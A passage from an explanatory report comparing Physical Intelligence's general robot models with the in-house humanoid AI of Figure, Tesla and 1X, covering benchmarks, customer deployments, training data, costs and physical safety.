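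In *MolmoSpaces*, a study led by the Allen Institute for AI, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in simulation. They tested π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 in rooms new to the models, again using a Franka arm and versions fine-tuned for it. Newer versions did better, and scores in simulation closely matched the ranking on real robots. Small changes in the wording of an instruction or the arm's starting position could cut success sharply, especially for older models. A model that struggles when the arm it was fine-tuned for starts in an unusual position is unlikely to do well with a different arm.

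π0.5 has done less well on RoboChallenge, a public benchmark that runs models on 30 tasks across four types of real robot. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives it a success rate of 21.2% on eight tasks that need two arms to work closely together, compared with 40% for Qwen's own model. On 11 tasks with a single ARX5 arm, *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports 12.7% for π0.5 and 33.6% for its own model. Both papers come from rivals, who had an incentive to highlight tasks where π0.5 did badly, and the scores may also depend on how well someone fine-tuned it. Still, they are far below the 90% or more that Physical Intelligence often gets from π0.7 on familiar tasks in its own tests.

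RoboChallenge also shows how far the field is from testing Hausman's idea directly. Its "generalist" category requires one model to do all of a given robot's tasks, but an entrant with four robots can submit four separately trained models. A single network that controlled all four would get no extra credit, even though Physical Intelligence wants to sell such a network.

### What customers still have to supply

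Commercial use offers another kind of evidence, since partners care more about finished work than benchmarks. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, Physical Intelligence (2026) compared its models to language models that app developers can use without training anything. Two partners, Weave and Ultra, described their experience in the same post.

Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. Weave had already fine-tuned π0.6 on its own data. When Physical Intelligence also added Weave's data to the model's initial training, repeated missed grasps fell by 42% per load, and remote staff intervened half as often.

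Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. One worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with staff ready to take over when it got stuck. If that figure is a share of time, a person would control the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The robots also packed more items per hour when Ultra's data went into the initial training, and they improved clearly with each generation from π0 to π0.6.

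These results support Hausman in one respect. Weave and Ultra build different robots for different jobs, yet both improved by switching to a newer version of the same model, and neither had to design its own. Adding Weave's recordings to the initial training also helped beyond what fine-tuning on them had achieved, so the model evidently learned more from them when it trained on them alongside data from other robots.

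But the same gains count against the stronger claim that a robot only needs to be connected. Weave's own recordings halved the interventions, and they would have added very little if skills from other robots had carried over completely. The general model had therefore been missing something about Weave's robots, its customers' clothes or the laundromat, though the comparison can't show which. A human-shaped robot or a single-purpose folding machine might also have improved with data from its own workplace.

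A more useful experiment would give a robot a new job and compare how many hours of demonstrations it needs with a general model and with a model trained from scratch. If the general model needed 10 hours and the other needed 100, the customer would still have to record demonstrations, but 90 fewer hours of them. It would also help to know whether Weave's laundry data improved Ultra's packing robots. The partners' accounts don't include either comparison.

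The Pi API, which opened in beta in October 2026, also relies on customers to bring data. Physical Intelligence says a developer uploads recordings, fine-tunes a model on the company's computers and then runs it over the internet. The developer uses the robot's failures to decide what to record next. Some early users had trouble with their network connections, which is a bigger problem for a moving arm than for a chatbot.

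The machines range from a driverless wheel loader to a two-armed robot called Axol. Physical Intelligence worked closely with Actor, the firm behind the loader, while Almond, which makes Axol, used the API more independently. After four days of trying and adjusting models, Almond had Axol smoothing the rough edges of metal parts used to build Axol itself. That is quick for a new industrial task, though Physical Intelligence doesn't give a success rate or say how many demonstrations Almond recorded.

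One company's models can control very different machines, but each customer gets a version fine-tuned for its own robot and job. This falls short of a single brain that works in any body, but it may be good enough for a business, especially if customers need less data of their own as the model learns from more robots.

### Humanoids

None of the π0.7 experiments used a humanoid, and recent humanoid research doesn't always test Physical Intelligence's models. *Coordinating Humanoid Loco-Manipulation through Action-Conditioned Latent Foresight* (2026) tested models on seven tasks with a real Unitree G1, a walking humanoid with jointed hands. The three existing models it used for comparison on the real robot were GR00T N1.7, Ψ0 and DiT4DiT, none of them from Physical Intelligence.

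In that study, each command to the G1 contained 78 numbers: 64 describing the motion of its body and 14 for the joints of its hands. The mobile manipulators that ran π0.5 needed only 18 or 19. Much of what π0.7 has learned about shirts, drawers and dishes might still be useful to a humanoid, since those objects behave the same way whichever robot handles them.

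## Why do Figure, Tesla and 1X build the humanoid and its AI together?

Figure, Tesla and 1X each make a humanoid and train its AI themselves, so none of them needs a model that works on other companies' robots. They expect a human-shaped robot to learn more easily from videos of people. Because their engineers control both the hand and the software, they can change either to suit the other. The three companies are at quite different stages.

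### Figure

Figure began with an outside AI supplier. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI and $675 million in funding, some of it from OpenAI's start-up fund, according to Fortune (2024). Less than a year later, Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, ended the partnership. The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI partnership* (2025) quotes his explanation: "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware." He also thought language models were becoming a commodity, and TweakTown's *US startup reports 'major breakthrough' in robot intelligence* quotes him calling them "the smallest piece of the puzzle".

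However, Figure had used OpenAI's models for vision and speech. Physical Intelligence's models produce movements, so Adcock's experience with OpenAI is a poor guide to how well they would work on his robots.

Figure's own model, Helix, is a VLA. Figure's *Helix* describes the original version, in which a slower part interprets the images and the instruction, and a faster part turns that interpretation into movements 200 times a second. The faster part controlled only the upper body at first. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a version in which it controls every joint from the legs to the fingers. It also reads cameras in the robot's palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, both new on the company's current robot, Figure 03.

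Figure's best-documented job was at a BMW plant in South Carolina. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the older Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts there in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, during a ten-month pilot in 2025. The investment research firm Sacra says 40 Figure 03 robots have since gone to the same plant, but no other source seems to confirm this.

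In November 2026, Adcock said Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on its campus and a factory that could make about 40,000 a year at full rate, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). But robots on Figure's campus aren't working for customers, and the company has published few numbers about the robots that are.

### Tesla

By October 21, 2026, Tesla had begun early production of Optimus in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors that day it would take at least a year to reach that rate, about 20,000 robots a week, because parts of the design were still changing. He expected to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around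 the clock.

Before then, Tesla has to improve the AI, the mechanical design and the robot's durability. Musk doesn't want an Optimus to wear out after a month of use. He agreed with one of his engineers that the hand is the main hardware problem, because the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but still survive constant wear.

Tesla's financial report didn't disclose how many robots the company had built, or any orders or revenue for them, according to the Chinese news article *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). An Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and whichever is hardest to get limits how many robots Tesla can finish.

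Collecting data is another problem. Tesla's cars record it while their owners drive, but no comparable fleet of humanoids is at work. According to Lambert, Tesla's solution is an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practice tasks. If each robot cost $20,000 to build, which is only a guess, the robots alone would cost $200 million to $400 million.

### 1X

1X is the only one of the three taking orders from households. Its robot, NEO, costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, with a refundable $200 deposit. Renting would cost as much as buying after about 40 months. Salvador reports that 1X promised to start US deliveries in 2026, with rentals later and deliveries to other countries from 2027. It is unclear how many households have a NEO so far.

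1X says NEO will arrive with only basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise tasks it can't yet manage. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an October article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, describes this as an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlling the robot. A human shape probably helps, since the operator's head and arms correspond to the robot's.

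This arrangement lets 1X sell a robot before its AI is ready, but the company can't rely on operators for long. If an operator cost $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 25 hours a month, or less than an hour a day, and leave nothing to cover the cost of the robot. Customers also have to accept that a stranger may sometimes see inside their home.

### Money and customers

Physical Intelligence has raised a lot of money without selling much either. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. Dina relays that this would nearly double its $11.5 billion valuation from earlier in the year, although the company had no revenue. Two existing investors, Avenir and Lux Capital, were in talks to lead the round. As of early December, there seemed to be no news that the round had closed.

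Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, so they have backed both strategies long before either has many paying customers.

| | Physical Intelligence | Figure | Tesla | 1X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Many, made by other companies | Figure 03, a humanoid | Optimus, a humanoid | NEO, a humanoid |
| Who makes the AI | In-house | In-house | In-house | In-house |
| Source of data | Many kinds of robot, customers' recordings, the web | Videos of people, plus data for each task | Videos of people and demonstrations; robots practicing in the planned academy | Remote operation, among other sources |
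| What is sold | Use of its models | Robots for businesses, with homes to follow | Nothing to outsiders yet | The robot, to buy or rent |
| Deployments | Partners' robots in a laundromat and warehouses | BMW pilot in 2025; 40 newer robots there, according to Sacra | No deliveries outside Tesla | Number of homes unclear |
| Revenue | None as of October 2026, according to Dina | Not public | None reported for Optimus | Not public |

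Other humanoid makers have sold little too. Agility Robotics, which has been selling humanoids for longer than its rivals, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The same article cites the founder of LinkerBot, who estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025. He thinks only a few thousand are working, and that most of the others were bought for entertainment.

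### Homes and tools made for people

The most familiar argument for humanoids is that people have built their surroundings, including stairs, door handles and kitchen counters, to suit the human body. A robot with the same shape could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace or designing a special machine. If it could do thousands of jobs, its maker would also have a far larger market than the maker of a robot that only loads dishwashers.

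Figure also argues for humanoids in homes specifically, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report. An arm fixed to a table can reach only the space around it, and a robot on wheels needs enough open floor to move and turn. In a cramped bedroom, a humanoid can step around the bed, lean over and reach across it.

That is plausible, but a human shape is only useful if the robot is also good with its hands. To do the laundry, for example, it has to button shirts as well as fit through doors. Brooks argues that a humanoid needs roughly human dexterity to make economic sense, because its selling point is that it can do what people do.

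Wheels also work in more places than Figure's argument might suggest. The wheeled mobile manipulators that ran π0.5 made beds in mock homes, a task Figure also chose for its own home tests. Stairs are a much better argument for legs. Someone would have to test a wheeled robot and a humanoid in the same homes to find out how much legs help elsewhere.

Factories need the human shape less, because an owner with enough repetitive work can change the building to suit the machine. According to Salvador, five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025. Few households would rearrange their rooms for a robot, so the argument for the human shape is stronger for 1X's household customers than for Tesla's first industrial ones.

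### Learning from videos of people

Figure's most interesting argument is that humanoids can learn from video of people more easily than other robots can. People have recorded billions of hours of video but very few hours of robots doing chores. *Project Go-Big* says humanoids have a "unique structural advantage" because they see and move much as people do. When a person reaches into a cupboard, the movement is closer to what a humanoid should do than to what a pincer on a wheeled base should do.

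To get suitable videos, Figure pays people to record themselves doing chores and other work. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that its app takes in 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of mobile manipulators doing household tasks when it trained π0.5. The two aren't equivalent, because Figure discards some of the video, and a video doesn't record the commands a robot would need to repeat the movement. But Figure takes in about a hundred times as many hours in a single day, so it could discard most of them and still have more.

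Figure's first result was modest. Its robot, trained only on first-person videos of people, could walk through a cluttered home when told to "go to the fridge", but the model only had to output the speed and direction of travel. A wheeled robot could use the same outputs, so the result is evidence that human video can teach navigation, but not that a robot needs a human shape to learn from it.

The company's September 2026 test of Helix 2.5 was much harder. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The model had trained on these three tasks elsewhere, but not in those homes or with the toys, towels and bedding used in the test. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, so putting away 13 toys and leaving one on the floor was a failure. A trial also failed if a person had to step in for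 safety.

The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A version without the human videos succeeded in 9%. Both versions had the same design and the same data for the three tasks, so the videos almost certainly caused most of the improvement. This is strong evidence for Figure's data strategy, but Figure ran the test itself and nobody has independently repeated it.

It is weaker evidence for the humanoid, since both versions ran on the same body. The 9% version also started from random numbers, without any general training, whereas Physical Intelligence would start from a model that had already learned from many robots and from the web. Comparing against a model like that would show whether human videos are better than the alternatives, not just better than no general training.

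Physical Intelligence has studied human video too. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs*, which it published in December 2025, describes an experiment on robots with grippers instead of humanlike hands. The researchers treated people as one more type of robot and trained the model on both robot recordings and first-person recordings of people. They then tested the robots in situations that only the human recordings had covered.

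The human recordings nearly doubled the model's performance in the new situations when it had first trained on a wide enough variety of scenes, tasks and robots, but helped little when it had trained on only a narrow range of robot data. The researchers think this variety taught the model to represent a person's actions and a robot's actions in similar ways.

So a robot doesn't need a human shape to learn from people. A humanoid may still learn more from each hour of video, especially for jobs that use several fingers, but neither company has tested that by training both kinds of robot on the same videos. More video wouldn't answer Brooks's objection that cameras don't record what people feel by touch.

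### One robot in large numbers

Making one kind of robot in large numbers should also make it cheaper. Suppose a company spends $100 million designing a hand. If it sells 1,000 robots, the design costs $100,000 per robot, but if it sells a million, it costs $100. This is why Tesla would install such a large production line before it has finished the hand. A company that sells AI models for dozens of different robots can't control how many of each its customers build.

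A million identical robots would also record data in the same format, with the same cameras in the same places. The AI could use all of it without having to learn what each number means on each machine, which is one of the harder parts of training on many bodies.

However, none of these companies has settled on one body yet. Figure has replaced its second robot with a third and is already talking about a fourth. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes hands for 1X's NEO with tendons, touch sensors and force control, and Tesla is still working on its own hands. Whenever a company changes the hand, what the AI learned with the old one may not carry over to the new one. Physical Intelligence is trying to solve the same problem, though a new hand usually differs less from the one it replaces than a wheel loader does from a tabletop arm.

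If Tesla builds 20,000 robots for its academy and then redesigns the fingers, the older recordings may be much less useful. Waiting for a finished hand would avoid this, but it would delay the practice that Tesla needs to improve the AI.

### Changing the robot to suit the AI

Sacra's *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids* gives the business case for Figure's approach. A humanoid has to combine what it sees and hears with the position of its joints, the limits of its battery and the behavior of its motors within a fraction of a second. Figure makes the batteries and motors as well as the AI, so it can look for the cheapest fix to a problem across all three.

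The palm cameras are an example. When a humanoid reaches into a cupboard, its own arm may block the view from its head. A camera in the palm can supply what the head camera misses, which better software can't do. Figure could add the camera and train Helix to use it in the same generation. Physical Intelligence would have to persuade a robot's manufacturer to add one, although many of the robots it works with already have cameras on their wrists.

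Work with customers can also improve the hardware. According to Sacra, the BMW pilot revealed problems with the electronics in Figure 02's forearm and wrist, and Figure redesigned them for its next robot. A company that supplied only the AI model might have learned that the wrist was failing but couldn't have replaced it.

The disadvantage is that the company has to get everything right. Tesla can't deliver a useful Optimus until the AI, the hand and the gears all work well enough. By contrast, if π0.7 runs on a customer's industrial arm, somebody else has already spent years making the arm reliable.

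### What happens when a humanoid falls

Brooks also thinks full-size walking robots are dangerous to stand near, and he advises people to stay at least three meters away. These robots stay upright by moving their legs forcefully, and if that fails, they fall with all that energy, possibly with their legs still moving.

A fall is much more dangerous when the robot is bigger. A robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions and materials, weighs about eight times as much. It also falls twice as far, so the fall releases about 16 times the energy. A video of a small humanoid falling harmlessly is therefore weak evidence that a full-size one would be safe around a child.

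Humanoid makers have several partial answers. One is to keep people away from the robot, as BMW did by adding safety barriers and partitions for its Figure pilot. Barriers can work in a factory but not in a kitchen, and needing them removes some of the advantage of a robot that fits into a workplace without changes. 1X has instead made its robot, NEO, light, at about 30 kilograms. Halving a robot's weight halves the energy of a fall from the same height. Adcock says Figure will sell to consumers only after it has proved that its robots are safe and reliable.

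Besides falling, a humanoid could hurt someone with its strength. Robert Gruendel, who used to lead product safety at Figure, sued the company in November 2025. He says it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a person's skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, and no court has tried his claims. This risk isn't unique to humanoids, since a strong arm on a wheeled base could also hurt someone.

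### Someone else's brain in a humanoid

A company can build a humanoid without building its AI. Google DeepMind has run its Gemini Robotics models on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, as well as on robots with fixed arms. Skild's general model has controlled humanoids. The Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are now trying to build a brain for humanoids, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*.

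This approach has started to bring in money. Dina reports that Skild said in September 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year. Skild sells software for many kinds of robot, so that total doesn't show how much humanoid makers would pay for an outside model.

These companies might be spending a lot unnecessarily on their own AI if a general model could do most of what their robots need. A humanoid maker could then fine-tune that model on recordings from its own robot, as Weave did with π0.6 for folding laundry, and spend its money on better hands and motors. It would still have to adapt the model to legs and fingers, and it would depend on another company for the AI, which Adcock refuses to outsource.
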